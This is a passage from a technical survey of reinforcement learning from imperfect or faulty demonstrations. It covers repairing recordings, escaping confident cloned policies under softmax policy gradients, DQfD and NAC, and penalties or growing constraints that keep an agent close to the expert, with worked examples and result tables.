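Outvoting noise also takes a fair amount of data, and it works better for some kinds of noise than others. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (Ding, Phielipp and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier experiment in which a reinforcement learner was given 20 demonstrations in each of four simulated tasks. The expert acted at random on 10% to 50% of steps, and in three of the tasks its other actions were noisy too. Adding a cloning objective barely improved on learning without demonstrations. A rival method, which trained a classifier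 to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's and rewarded the agent for fooling it, did much better. The paper suggests that the agent can earn this reward by moving in the right direction, without having to match each action.

The cloning objective used squared error, which may have made the problem worse. If random actions average out to zero, an expert who acts at random half the time demonstrates, on average, a movement half as strong as the correct one. More data would only bring the clone closer to that half-strength movement.

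### Repairing the faulty part

*SynIL* points out that discarding a whole recording also discards its good parts, along with information about how the environment responds to actions. Several methods therefore try to remove or correct only the bad part. They all need information beyond the demonstrations to identify the bad part, and they differ mainly in what information they use.

Dasgupta's method, built for demonstrators who sabotage the task on purpose, needs a set of recordings known to be clean. The program cuts each recording into two or three equal parts and compares each part with the clean set by how often the same states and actions occur and by the distance between the paths. A classifier then accepts or rejects the part. Similarity alone would reject good but unfamiliar solutions, so the program also accepts a rejected part if its reward is close to that of the clean recordings.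 It can still accept parts with a few wrong moves at key states. The program then trains a separate policy for each part of the task and runs the policies in sequence.

When the errors were in the last 30% of actions in 60% of the recordings, this method kept the first halves, rejected the second halves and raised the reward from 144 to 277. But whenever it rejected both halves, the reward was still 268.76, presumably the result of training on the clean set alone. When it kept one half, the reward was between 261 and 277. So rejecting bad data clearly helped the clone, but keeping the good halves added almost nothing here. It might add more if clean recordings were scarce.

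LOPAL, the method of Heidersberger and colleagues, needs a quality score for every moment of every demonstration. In their main experiment, people guided a robot arm along a pipe, and a moment counted as bad if the probe lost contact. LOPAL smooths these scores over time and fits a statistical model of how position and quality vary during the movement. It then uses the model to find the position associated with unusually high quality at each stage, so the robot follows whichever demonstration was best at that point. Where no demonstration was good, LOPAL draws a straight line between the nearest good points. The robot slows down there and turns on a light, so that a person can push it onto a better path.

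With this method, the arm traced up to 27.31% more of the pipe without losing contact than with a model that ignored quality. In a driving simulation with 15 flawed demonstrations, using LOPAL's local scores significantly reduced time off the track, but so did deleting the bad moments. A reinforcement learner that started from the same demonstrations avoided all penalties, though it needed about 430 further practice episodes.

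The scores record where a penalty occurs, which may not be where the mistake was made. A driver who enters a bend too fast gets the penalty a moment later, and an expert who takes the left exit in the corridor gets no penalty. Local scoring also does not always improve results. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) scored each phase of a task with whichever quality metric worked best for that phase. Across three robot tasks, this was never the best of the three methods compared for selecting demonstrations, and on two tasks it was the worst.

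Puranic, Baras and colleagues (2026) rewrite the faulty recordings in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*. An engineer has to supply a rough model of how the robot moves and a temporal behaviour tree, a formal description of the task built from conditions such as "eventually reach the goal" and "always avoid collisions". For each recording that breaks the conditions, an optimiser finds a nearby path that satisfies them and the robot could follow. Each repair took under three seconds. A reinforcement learner then receives a bonus for staying near the repaired paths.

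In a task where two robots had to reach two goals, agents trained this way had 47% lower collision costs than agents trained with an expert-designed reward, and both groups always reached the goals. With one robot, the costs were similar. No experiment used a bonus based on the unrepaired recordings, so it's unclear how much the repair contributed. The method also finds only faults that violate its conditions. If the condition for the corridor were "eventually reach an exit", a recording that ended at the left exit would pass.

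In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, Poole and Lee (2026) have a person watch replays of the imperfect demonstrations and press a key to mark actions as good or bad. Training then adds a penalty to the usual imitation objective. At the default settings, the penalty for a bad action is about 2.3 times the probability that the policy gives it, and marking an action as good puts the same penalty on all the alternatives. In their navigation task, the bad marks alone worked about as well as both kinds together.

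The agent had to reach a goal by a prescribed route, either through the centre of an area or along its boundary. It had 10 good demonstrations and 50 imperfect ones. None of the imperfect demonstrations reached the goal, and many crossed the centre, but few followed the boundary. Poole and Lee added the labels to ReCOIL, an existing method for data of mixed quality, and also trained two standard imitation methods on the 10 good demonstrations alone. The table shows the share of trials in which the agent reached the goal.

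| Training data and method | Centre route | Boundary route |
|---|---|---|
| All 60, ReCOIL without labels | 86% | 59% |
| All 60, ReCOIL with labels | 95% | 71% |
| 10 good only, behaviour cloning | 71% | 85% |
| 10 good only, IQ-Learn | 80% | 88% |

Labels helped on both routes. On the centre route they also cut the share of steps that broke the rules from 15% to 2%. But on the boundary route and in a simulated walking task, ignoring the imperfect demonstrations worked better than labelling them and took less effort. Training on the good demonstrations alone is therefore worth trying before labelling the imperfect ones.

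### Choosing what to do with the data

- Discard demonstrations that earn no more than random play, or that repeat the same false action when nothing outside the data shows what the right one is. If there are enough good demonstrations, also discard imperfect ones that rarely overlap with the behaviour you want.
- Repair a demonstration if the fault is confined to one stretch and a penalty signal, a task description or a clean example shows how to correct it.
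- Down-weight demonstrations if their errors are scattered or some demonstrators are less skilled, as long as the right action is still the most common one in each state that matters.
- Use a demonstration only for exploration if it reaches a good reward by a poor route and the agent will go on to train on reward. The corridor expert who dithers before taking the right exit can help in this way. The one who always leaves by the left exit can't, because those recordings never reach anything better.

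## Starting the agent from copied demonstrations

The most common way to use demonstrations is to train a policy to clone them and then train it further with reinforcement learning. The Go program AlphaGo learned from 30 million expert moves before it began to improve by playing itself. Developers of language models call the cloning stage supervised fine-tuning. Wang and Liu compare LEARN-SAM with an agent pre-trained by cloning.

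An agent that starts from copied demonstrations chooses its actions alone, so it can't lose influence to a frozen expert whose weight keeps rising, as the learner does in the two-step task. It can still fail in two ways. If cloning has given a wrong action a very high probability, reward training may take a very long time to lower it. Reward training may also erase the copied skill almost immediately, before the agent has learned anything to replace it.

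### Slow escape from a confident policy

The slowness comes from the rule behind the plateau example in the introduction, that an action's parameter θ(a), also called its logit, moves at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. The rule follows from the softmax function. In a task with a single state, where action a earns reward r(a), raising the logit of action a slightly raises its probability π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of every other action b at the rate π(a)π(b). The average reward J therefore changes at the rate

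∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a)(1 − π(a)) · r(a) − Σ π(a)π(b) · r(b) = π(a) · [r(a) − J]

where the sum runs over the other actions. The bracket is the advantage. If a clone gives the right action a probability of one in a thousand, that action's logit moves at a thousandth of its advantage.

The plateau example had rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. A policy like that could come from cloning an expert who nearly always takes the worst action. With a step size of 0.4, the first update is:

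| Reward | Probability | Advantage | Probability × advantage | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0100 | 0.851 | 0.0085 | +0.0034 | 0.0102 |
| 0.9 | 0.0500 | 0.751 | 0.0376 | +0.0150 | 0.0516 |
| 0.1 | 0.9400 | −0.049 | −0.0461 | −0.0184 | 0.9382 |

The second update brings the probabilities to 0.0104, 0.0533 and 0.9363. Both better actions are gaining, so nothing looks wrong yet. The agent picks the second-best action more than half the time after about 40 updates. The best action's probability peaks at about 3%, then falls as the second-best action keeps gaining. After 450 updates the probabilities are roughly 0.005, 0.991 and 0.004, and the best action doesn't start to recover until about update 2,000.

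The example comes from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), where the escape took more than 7,000 updates. When they swapped the two small probabilities, so that the best action started at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the agent was close to the optimum after 100 updates.

So the agent had little trouble giving up the expert's action, but it got stuck on the second-best action, which had started with five times the probability of the best one. The result depends on how a clone divides the small probability it leaves for actions the expert rarely or never takes, and the demonstrations contain little or no information about that.

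For three actions with rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃, Mei and colleagues also show that the best action's probability has passed its lowest point once it is at least (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂)) times the worst action's probability. Here this threshold is 4, but it would be 8.5 if the second-best action earned 0.95. The agent therefore stays stuck longest when the second-best action is nearly as good as the best, though it also loses less reward by being stuck.

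The delay can be far worse when many states depend on one another. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* constructs tasks with at most three actions per state in which the agent needs at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring its average shortfall down to 0.07, when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Here |S| is the number of states, η is the step size and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The theorem requires a discount factor γ above 0.96, a step size below (1 − γ)²/5 and a large enough number of states. Since 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks, the exponent itself grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

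The main states form a chain. If one state takes T updates, the state two places later takes at least about T^1.5. Ignoring constants, if T is 1,000, the states two, four and six places later would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion updates.

The agent in this theorem has exact gradients, starts with equal probabilities for all actions and begins its episodes in every state equally often. Its slow learning can't be caused by noise or a bad clone, so starting from a uniform policy does not guarantee fast learning. But these are worst cases, constructed to be hard. They are also specific to the ordinary gradient, because the known bound for natural gradient methods does not depend on the number of states.

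### Giving rare successes more weight

*Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) proposes a change to the update that makes this kind of trap much weaker. It defines an action's surprisal as −log π(a), which is large for rare actions, and its "delight" as advantage times surprisal. The program multiplies each action's contribution to the gradient by a gate,

gate(a) = σ(delight(a) / T)

where σ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1, and T is an adjustable temperature. The gate is close to 1 for a rare action that turns out very well, close to 0 for a rare action that turns out very badly, and about ½ for anything the agent already does most of the time.

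The effect is easiest to see after 450 updates, when the agent's probabilities for the best, second-best and worst actions were 0.005, 0.991 and 0.004. The average reward is 0.8973, and the second-best action earns 0.9. This small positive advantage exists only because the agent occasionally takes the worst action, which lowers the average. Multiplied by the probability of 0.991, the advantage raises the second-best action's logit at a rate of 0.0027, five times as fast as the best action's. With the gate at T = 1, the worst action's contribution shrinks to about 1% of its normal size, so the best action's logit rises at about 0.0003 and the second-best action's falls at about the same rate.

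Mei and Osband show that this holds more generally near a policy that strongly favours a sub-optimal action. In this example, the ordinary gradient favours the second-best action over the best one whenever the best action's probability is less than 4 times the worst action's. Under their approximation, the threshold becomes 4 times the square of the worst action's probability as T approaches zero. If the worst action has a probability of 1%, the threshold is 4% for the ordinary gradient and 0.04% under the approximation.

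They also bound the escape time in this limit, where the update ignores every action with a negative advantage. The policy either makes the best action as likely as the favourite or leaves the neighbourhood within a time of

(4K / (Δ · ε)) · log(π(favourite) / π(best))

where K is the number of actions, Δ is the difference in reward between the best action and the favourite, and ε is the probability that the agent initially gives to everything except the favourite. The best action must start with at least 1/K of ε. (The start in the table misses this condition, since 0.01 is less than a third of 0.06.)

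The bound that Mei and Osband call logarithmic is logarithmic in the ratio of the two probabilities, but it also has ε in the denominator, and a confident clone makes ε small. If cloning leaves a tenth as much probability for the other actions, the bound becomes more than ten times as large. With only two actions, there is no worse third action to suppress, so the gated update is no faster than the ordinary one at the same step size. The gate removes the pull of bad alternatives, but the agent still learns slowly about an action it almost never tries.

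In simulations with three actions, Mei and Osband shrank the gap between the two best rewards from 0.5 to 0.01. The escape time grew almost in proportion to 1/gap with the gate, and much faster without it.

They also ran an experiment that resembles learning from systematically false demonstrations. They trained a neural network to label every image of a handwritten digit as the same wrong digit for between 1 and 10,000 steps, then trained it by reward for 10,000 more. Averaged over 100 runs, the final error rose steadily with the amount of wrong pre-training under the ordinary gradient but stayed flat with the gate. However, every wrong digit earned zero reward, so no action was worse than the cloned one. The speed-up must therefore have a different cause from the mechanism in the theorem, perhaps the extra weight on rare successes.

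The guarantees assume that each state has its own parameters, which is not true of a neural network. Mei and Osband give a small counterexample. The agent lands in one of two states with equal probability and must take a risky action with the same probability p in both. The risky action earns 10 in one state and −100 in the other, while the safe action earns 0. The average reward is −45p, so the agent should never take the risky action, and the ordinary gradient takes p to 0. In the limit of zero temperature, the gated gradient is 5p(1 − p)(1 − 11p), so p settles at 1/11, where the average reward is about −4.1. At T = 1, p settles near 0.116. The gate discards the large penalty because it comes from a rare action with a bad outcome.

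*Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) therefore describes the rule as deliberately biased. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) identifies another weak point, which is a rare action whose reward varies a lot. This is probably because lucky outcomes open the gate and unlucky ones close it, so an action with a poor average reward can look attractive.

### Collapse of the copied skill

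The opposite failure produces a learning curve that starts high, drops to almost nothing and then slowly recovers. Kadkol and Wong give a detailed example. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 write the advice as a program, and prompted it again with corrections when the program failed. The program for the key-and-box task had eight sub-skills, such as finding the key and opening the door. They made 15 faulty versions by replacing one or two of five chosen sub-skills with random moves.

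They trained a deep Q-network (DQN) with each version. A DQN is a neural network that estimates the return of each action, called its Q-value, and usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. At first the agent also followed the program on 25% of steps and moved at random on another 25%, and each share fell to 2.5% early in training. They compared two ways of preparing the network.

The more direct way fits the Q-values to the program's successful episodes. Since the network learns only from actions the program took, it tends to repeat them, mistakes included. The alternative, called value warm-start, copies how good each state is and leaves out which action to take:

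1. Run the program for 200 episodes and keep the failures as well as the successes.
2. Clone it into a policy that sees only what the agent can see.
3. Run that clone for another 200 episodes and record the return that followed each step.
4. Train a network to predict this return from the agent's view of the state.
5. Copy the prediction into the Q-value of every action, so that the agent starts with no preference among actions.

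With value warm-start, agents whose advice was random for opening the door or picking up the key reached a return of about 0.9 within roughly 500,000 steps, while an unaided DQN stayed near zero. When the advice was random for the walk to the door, following it alone earned only 0.56, but the agent learned only slightly more slowly. Learning was clearly slower when the search for the box was random, as described in the introduction. With two faults in the advice, most agents reached a high return after 1 to 1.5 million steps. The slowest, whose advice was random on the way to both the door and the box, levelled off around 0.6, with large differences between runs.

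Agents that started from the program's actions did much worse. Most began with a high return but fell to nearly zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps. After 2 million steps, those with one faulty sub-skill had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7, and one version with two faults reached about 0.2. Value warm-start began near zero and showed no such drop.

The collapse also happened with random door-opening and random key pickup, which barely weaken the advice, although these agents started highest and took longest to fall. Bad advice therefore can't be the main cause. The withdrawal of the program's help early in training can't be the main cause either, because agents with value warm-start lost that help on the same schedule. Kadkol and Wong argue that reward training overwrote the imitated behaviour before the agent had learned to make up for the faulty sub-skill.

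The experiment is small. Each curve averages five training runs (seeds), and all the tests with controlled faults used one task. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of copying values rather than actions, because value warm-start learned from failed episodes and complete returns, whereas the action-copying method discarded failures and passed the final reward back a few steps at a time.

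The network's Q-values for actions outside the demonstrations are arbitrary, which probably contributes to the problem. Suppose there are seven actions, and each of the six undemonstrated ones has an independent 20% chance of accidentally getting a higher estimate than the demonstrated action. The chance that at least one is higher is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. Such errors can spread because a DQN takes the action with the highest estimate and also uses the highest estimate when it updates earlier states.

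Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, saw a similar drop in a driving game when they used a clone's logits as starting Q-values. Logits rank actions but do not estimate returns, so the first updates had to rescale all the Q-values.

*FORCE* (2026) attributes the initial collapse to the agent visiting new states that the value estimates don't cover. To fix this, it runs the pre-trained policy briefly, adds those recordings to the original data, and retrains the value estimates on the combined data before full training begins.

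A skill can also disappear when the estimates are sound, because exploration changes which behaviour is best. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, trained agents to decide which of 51 power-station units to run over 72 hours. Agents trained from scratch ran about twice as many units as necessary, at 39–64% higher cost. While exploring, an agent sometimes switches off a unit at random, so running spare units protects it from expensive shortages.

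Pramita and O'Sullivan trained an agent to copy an exact solver's schedules. Ordinary fine-tuning then made it drift back towards running too many units, while cautious fine-tuning kept it within 2.6% of the optimal cost. Their explanation is that the copied schedule is best only for an agent that carries it out without random errors, so better value estimates alone would not have preserved it. This is supported by their finding that adding exploration noise to a policy that ran few units also made it run more.

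### Keeping the demonstrations in the replay buffer

Agents that learn Q-values usually store their experience in a replay buffer and draw training examples from it. Demonstrations can go into the same buffer and stay there, so the agent keeps seeing them after cloning ends. The best-known method of this kind is DQfD, which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, designed to deal with arbitrary Q-values. It adds a margin loss for each demonstrated action a_E:

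loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

where m(a) is 0 for the demonstrated action and 0.8 for all others. If the demonstrated action has a Q-value of 0.5 and its closest rival 0.4, the loss is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. It reaches zero only when the demonstrated action is at least 0.8 above every other. The agent also learns from reward, over one step and over ten, so that the values are consistent from one state to the next. It makes 750,000 updates on the demonstrations alone before it starts to act. From then on, the margin loss applies only to the demonstrations, which the program never deletes and samples with extra priority.

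Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, with 3 to 12 episodes of human play for each. In the first million steps, DQfD beat a strong learner that had no demonstrations on 41 games, and that learner took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD outscored the best human episode in 14 games, whereas pure imitation scored below the human in every game. When they removed the margin loss, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly.

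However, a permanent margin loss can keep the agent choosing a wrong action. In the corridor with two exits, stepping left from cell 1 is worth 0.5 and stepping right is worth 0.81, but one of the experts always steps left. Suppose training fits both values by squared error and adds the margin loss with weight λ. For λ below 1.11, the minimum is at Q(left) = 0.5 + λ/2 and Q(right) = 0.81 − λ/2. The agent therefore steps left whenever λ exceeds 0.31, the difference between the true values. At λ = 1, the weight in DQfD, the Q-values are 1.0 for left and 0.31 for right. The margin loss doesn't apply to the agent's own experience, so adding a lot of that experience lowers the effective λ.

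DQfD can therefore correct demonstrated mistakes that lose enough reward to outweigh the margin, but keep smaller ones. This may explain why its published results differ so much. In Gao and colleagues' small grid world, two routes led to the same reward, and DQfD never switched from the longer one shown in the demonstrations. The routes differed only in how much the delay discounted the reward, so the agent probably lost little by taking the longer one. In the Atari games where DQfD beat its demonstrator, the human's mistakes may have lost far more reward.

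Gao and colleagues' own method, Normalized Actor-Critic (NAC), found the shorter route. It has no imitation loss and uses the same reward-based objective for demonstrations and for the agent's own experience. The policy is a softmax of the Q-values. If an action a turns out better than its Q-value predicted, the update changes the Q-value of each action b in proportion to

[1 if b = a, otherwise 0] − π(b)

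so the demonstrated action goes up and its rivals go down. This makes the agent follow the demonstrations where it has no other evidence. If the demonstrated action turns out worse than predicted, the signs reverse. The demonstrations must therefore include rewards, which many recordings of human behaviour lack.

In the driving game, Gao and colleagues corrupted 30%, 50% or 80% of the demonstration data by having the expert take the action it rated worst. NAC outperformed both DQfD and cloning at every level. When the demonstrations were nine hours of play by three non-experts, DQfD was better at first but NAC soon overtook it. With only 30 minutes of data, NAC performed about as well as the imitation methods when all learned from demonstrations alone.

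NAC's derivation calls for reweighting the demonstrations to correct for the expert choosing actions differently from the agent, but this correction made performance worse and the final version omits it. The update also has the same softmax form as the policy gradient, so NAC may be slow to correct a wrong action that the agent already chooses with high probability. Gao and colleagues did not test for this.

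### How long to clone, how much randomness to keep and what to copy

The longer an agent clones a wrong action, the longer it takes to unlearn it. In a state with two actions, n cloning updates with step size η reduce the probability of the undemonstrated action to about 1/(2ηn) when n is large. If that action is better by Δ, reward training at the same step size needs about n/Δ updates to bring its probability back to 1/2. With Δ = 0.1, undoing 1,000 cloning updates takes about 10,000 reward updates, or about 200,000 if the agent reaches the state in only one episode in twenty.

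*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2022) proves a related result for reward training. After n policy gradient updates towards one of two actions, the agent needs at least n opposite updates to get back to where it started. If the agent instead trains on the highest-valued action as a label, as in cloning, it needs at most 2 + (1/η) · log(1 + 2ηn) updates, which is about 78 for η = 0.1 and n = 10,000. The proof assumes the agent has the exact value of every action, which a newly cloned agent doesn't. But the result suggests that a few corrected demonstrations of a false action would repair a clone much faster than reward would.

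It makes sense to stop cloning when the clone's return in real episodes stops rising, even if its prediction error is still falling. If the program discards the demonstrations when reward training begins, it should stop cloning altogether at that point. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) found that an agent that went on cloning without the demonstrations lost the variety in its behaviour, and its value estimates then worsened for lack of varied data.

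The value estimates also need some training before they have much influence, though a little may be enough. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) clones only the policy, then trains new value estimates for 0.5% of the total training steps. Letting those estimates guide the policy during this warm-up generally improved later results, even though the estimates had barely been trained.

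If the agent's actions are somewhat random, it keeps trying alternatives that reward training can then reinforce. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) measures how available these alternatives are by comparing the clone's action probabilities with the demonstrator's. If the clone is only a tenth as likely as the demonstrator to take some action, it may need ten times as many attempts before it takes that action. The comparison covers only actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes, so it does not help when every demonstration contains the same wrong action.

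A common way to keep the policy random is to add an entropy bonus to the reward, equal to a temperature τ times the randomness of the policy. Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, this speeds up convergence, but to a policy that remains partly random. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the agent ends up choosing the best action only 73% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 50% at τ = 0.5. They suggest keeping the bonus until the best action is the most likely one and then removing it. Their bound on how long the bonus is needed grows like e^(1/τ), which is about 7 for τ = 0.5 and 22,000 for τ = 0.1, so a strong bonus for a short time looks better than a weak one for a long time. The power-station results suggest avoiding too much randomness where a single random action can be expensive.

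Whether to copy actions or values depends mainly on how well the agent must perform at the start. A long period of near-zero return is unacceptable for a robot or a power grid, so copying actions is the natural choice, with cautious updates and warmed-up value estimates. In a simulator, early failures waste only computing time, and value warm-start avoids building in a preference for the expert's wrong actions.

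Copied values can still mislead, because they measure how well the clone does from each state. If the clone fails from a state, that state looks worthless even when a better policy would succeed there. If neither the expert nor the clone ever reaches a state, its value is a guess based on no data from that state.

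## Rewarding or forcing the agent to stay close to the expert

Pre-training relies on the demonstrations mainly at the start. Other methods keep using them by making the agent's objective depend partly on how closely it resembles the expert. The agent still chooses every action itself. If the expert is sub-optimal, the objective should depend on this resemblance early in training but not later.

### Penalties and constraints

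The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the return:

objective = return − L × (distance from the expert's behaviour)

Suppose a single number x describes the policy, the return is −(x − 1)², and the penalty for moving away from the expert is Lx². The expert is at x = 0 and returns −1, while the best policy is x = 1 and returns 0. The return minus the penalty is highest at x = 1/(1 + L), so with L = 1 training settles at x = 0.5, where the return is 0.25 below the best. In general, the shortfall is (L/(1 + L))², which is 0.83 at L = 10 and 0.008 at L = 0.1. Engineers often anneal the penalty, meaning that they shrink L during training. In this example, the shortfall shrinks quickly as L falls but reaches zero only at L = 0.

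With a constraint, the agent instead maximises the return within a limit, such as x² ≤ d. With d = 0.25 it stops at x = 0.5, as it does with a penalty of L = 1. Any d below 1 gives the same answer as a penalty with L = 1/√d − 1. At d = 1 the agent reaches x = 1 and loses no return. A constraint therefore acts like a penalty whose weight drops to exactly zero once the limit is loose enough. But nobody knows in advance how far the best policy is from the expert.

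This example has only one peak, which makes both methods look safer than they are. In the earlier two-step task, the expert always stops for 0.6, although going on can earn 1. An agent acting alone starts with a probability of 0.5 of going on (p1) and 0.5 of choosing correctly in state 2 (p2). If training changes both probabilities directly, using exact gradients and equal step sizes, the agent reaches a return of 1.

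We now subtract a penalty of c × p1 and remove it once p1 has fallen to zero. With c = 0.5, p2 has risen to 0.77 by then, so going on is worthwhile as soon as the penalty disappears, and the return climbs to 1. With c = 2, p2 has reached only 0.56, which is below the 0.6 that stopping earns, so the agent keeps stopping and earning 0.6 even without the penalty. Annealing restores the right objective, but by then the agent may be at a local optimum. An agent that learns from samples is even worse off, because once it always stops, it has no episodes from which to learn that it should go on.

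A constraint on p1 can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent first lowers p1 to the limit and then trains on reward alone, while the limit slowly rises. If the limit starts at 0.25, the agent keeps improving in state 2 and eventually earns 1. If it starts at 0.05, the agent reaches state 2 too rarely to improve there in time, and p1 falls to zero with p2 at only 0.51. Raising the limit later makes no difference, because p1 is already well below it.

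### POfD's bonus for resembling the expert

For a real policy, the distance has to cover many states and actions. Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. Their method, POfD, trains a classifier called a discriminator to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's. The agent then trains on the reward

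r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · log D(s, a)

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the pair came from the agent, and λ sets the size of the bonus. A pair that only the agent produces has D close to 1 and earns almost no bonus. A pair that both produce equally often has D = 0.5 and earns 0.69λ, and one that the expert produces nine times as often earns 2.3λ. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy.

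This formula shows what happens to a false action. Take a single state where the expert always chooses the false action and another action earns Δ more. If the agent takes the false action a fraction f of the time, a perfect discriminator gives it D = f/(1 + f), so its bonus is λ · log(1 + 1/f). The bonus grows as the action becomes rarer, and training settles where it equals Δ:

f = 1/(e^(Δ/λ) − 1)

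If Δ is below 0.69λ, the agent always takes the false action. In the corridor, where the two exits differ by Δ = 0.31, this happens at λ = 0.5. The agent takes the false action 55% of the time at λ = 0.3 and about 5% of the time at λ = 0.1, but it never stops taking it completely.

Kang and colleagues' guarantee of improvement assumes that, early in training, the expert's actions have a higher advantage than the agent's by some margin. This is reasonable when the agent is untrained, but it is false once the agent has overtaken the expert, and the agent still gets a bonus for staying close to the expert after that point.

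Their own results were nevertheless excellent. They gave the agent one imperfect recording and a sparse reward for moving forward. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the recording scored 794 and the agent reached 3,652. On Walker2d, the recording scored 1,701 and the agent reached 7,687. Agents trained on the full, dense reward reached 3,571 on Hopper and 6,717 on Walker2d. So a bonus of this kind doesn't necessarily keep the agent close to the expert, presumably because a reward for every unit of distance can outweigh the bonus when λ is modest.

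### A tolerance that grows

Jing and colleagues replaced the penalty with a constraint because they expected imperfect experts to be common. They call an expert imperfect if its policy is a local optimum with a lower return than the best policy, or if it is not a local optimum at all. They then state three propositions:

1. At the best policy, the distance to a perfect expert has zero slope, so a penalty does not push the agent away. With an imperfect expert, this fails under certain conditions. (In the example above, the penalty has a slope of 2L at x = 1.)
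2. A policy at which the penalised objective converges need not maximise the original return, and under the same conditions it is strictly worse than the best policy.
3. Some finite tolerance d exists such that the best policy lies within distance d of the expert.

The third proposition is the basis for using a constraint, but it is weak. It holds for any expert, however bad, because one can set the tolerance d to whatever the distance is. For a very bad expert, a tolerance that large may allow nearly every policy and so provide no guidance. Jing and colleagues also argue that an agent within the tolerance learns only from reward and so ends up at the optimum. This doesn't follow, because a local optimum can also lie within the tolerance, as the two-step task shows.

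Their method measures distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This compares the similarity between the agent's state-action pairs and the expert's with the similarity within each set, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Each update works as follows:

1. The agent collects episodes, and the program estimates the slopes of the return and the discrepancy.
2. If a small policy change can satisfy the current tolerance, the program chooses the one that most improves the return.
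3. If no small change can, as often happens at the start, the program ignores the reward and just reduces the discrepancy.
4. The tolerance grows by a factor of 1 + ε.

With ε = 0.002, the tolerance takes about 700 updates to grow fourfold. With ε = 10⁻⁶, it takes 1.4 million, so the constraint is effectively fixed.

Jing and colleagues tested this on six control tasks with sparse rewards and one recording from a partly trained agent. They ran each method at least five times and measured its performance by each task's original reward. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard policy gradient method, learned from the sparse reward alone.

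| | MountainCar | DoublePendulum | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 81 | 1,488 | 970 | 1,844 | 2,110 | 1,942 |
| PPO, reward only | −1 | 303 | 17 | 2 | 979 | −2,333 |
| MMD imitation only | 83 | 218 | 119 | 9 | 162 | 968 |
| Pre-training | 83 | 8,929 | 1,356 | 2,607 | 3,832 | −5,377 |
| POfD | 45 | 628 | 32 | −1 | 2,802 | −69 |
| Fixed penalty | −120 | 1,903 | 1,225 | 286 | 1,518 | −3,711 |
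| Annealed penalty | 79 | 1,672 | 1,220 | 282 | 2,593 | −117 |
| Growing tolerance | 83 | 9,331 | 2,330 | 3,484 | 4,107 | 2,646 |

The growing tolerance scored highest on every task. Ordinary pre-training came second on five of the six, and was within about 7% of the growing tolerance on three of them. Pre-training did badly on Ant, a four-legged robot, where it scored lower than learning without a demonstration. Annealing the penalty helped on three tasks and made little difference on Hopper and Walker2d.

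The penalties did so badly that the second proposition can't be the main reason. The expert's own policy incurs no penalty, so the best policy under a penalised objective must get at least as much reward as the expert. Yet the fixed penalty ended below the demonstration on four tasks. This argument isn't conclusive, because the agents trained on the sparse reward and the scores in the table use the original one, but it suggests that training failed to optimise the penalised objective. The HalfCheetah results also fit this explanation. The growing tolerance stayed ahead of POfD and pre-training there even when all the demonstrations came from a perfect expert, although a penalty does no harm in that case according to the first proposition.

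*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found that a common penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's action probabilities and a cloned expert's, can slow learning severely or prevent it entirely. This may be because the penalty grows rapidly as the clone becomes more confident. If both policies choose a continuous action with normally distributed noise, the main term of the penalty is the squared difference between their average actions divided by 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the clone's actions. For a difference of 0.5, this term is 0.5 when σ = 0.5 and 1,250 when σ = 0.01. The penalty can therefore outweigh the reward in states where the clone is confident despite having no data. The paper's remedy is a non-parametric clone, which can remain uncertain in states far from the demonstrations.

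The starting tolerance matters too. Jing and colleagues tried fixed tolerances from 1 down to 10⁻⁶ on HalfCheetah. Loose tolerances gave no useful guidance, and tight ones lowered the final return. Letting a tight tolerance grow generally worked better than keeping it fixed, and moderate changes in the growth rate made little difference. They did not repeat this test on other tasks.

Later work keeps the idea but tries to reduce the computation it needs or make it more responsive. Wang (2024), in *Trajectory-Oriented Policy Optimization with Sparse Rewards*, also limits an MMD distance, but turns the constrained problem into an ordinary policy gradient with a reward based on the demonstrations. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, criticise the amount of computation Jing and colleagues'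 method needs. They also criticise preset decay schedules, which reduce the expert's influence whether or not the expert is still useful. Their method instead weights each demonstrated action by a critic ensemble's confidence that it is better than the agent's own action.

### Shaping the reward without changing the best policy

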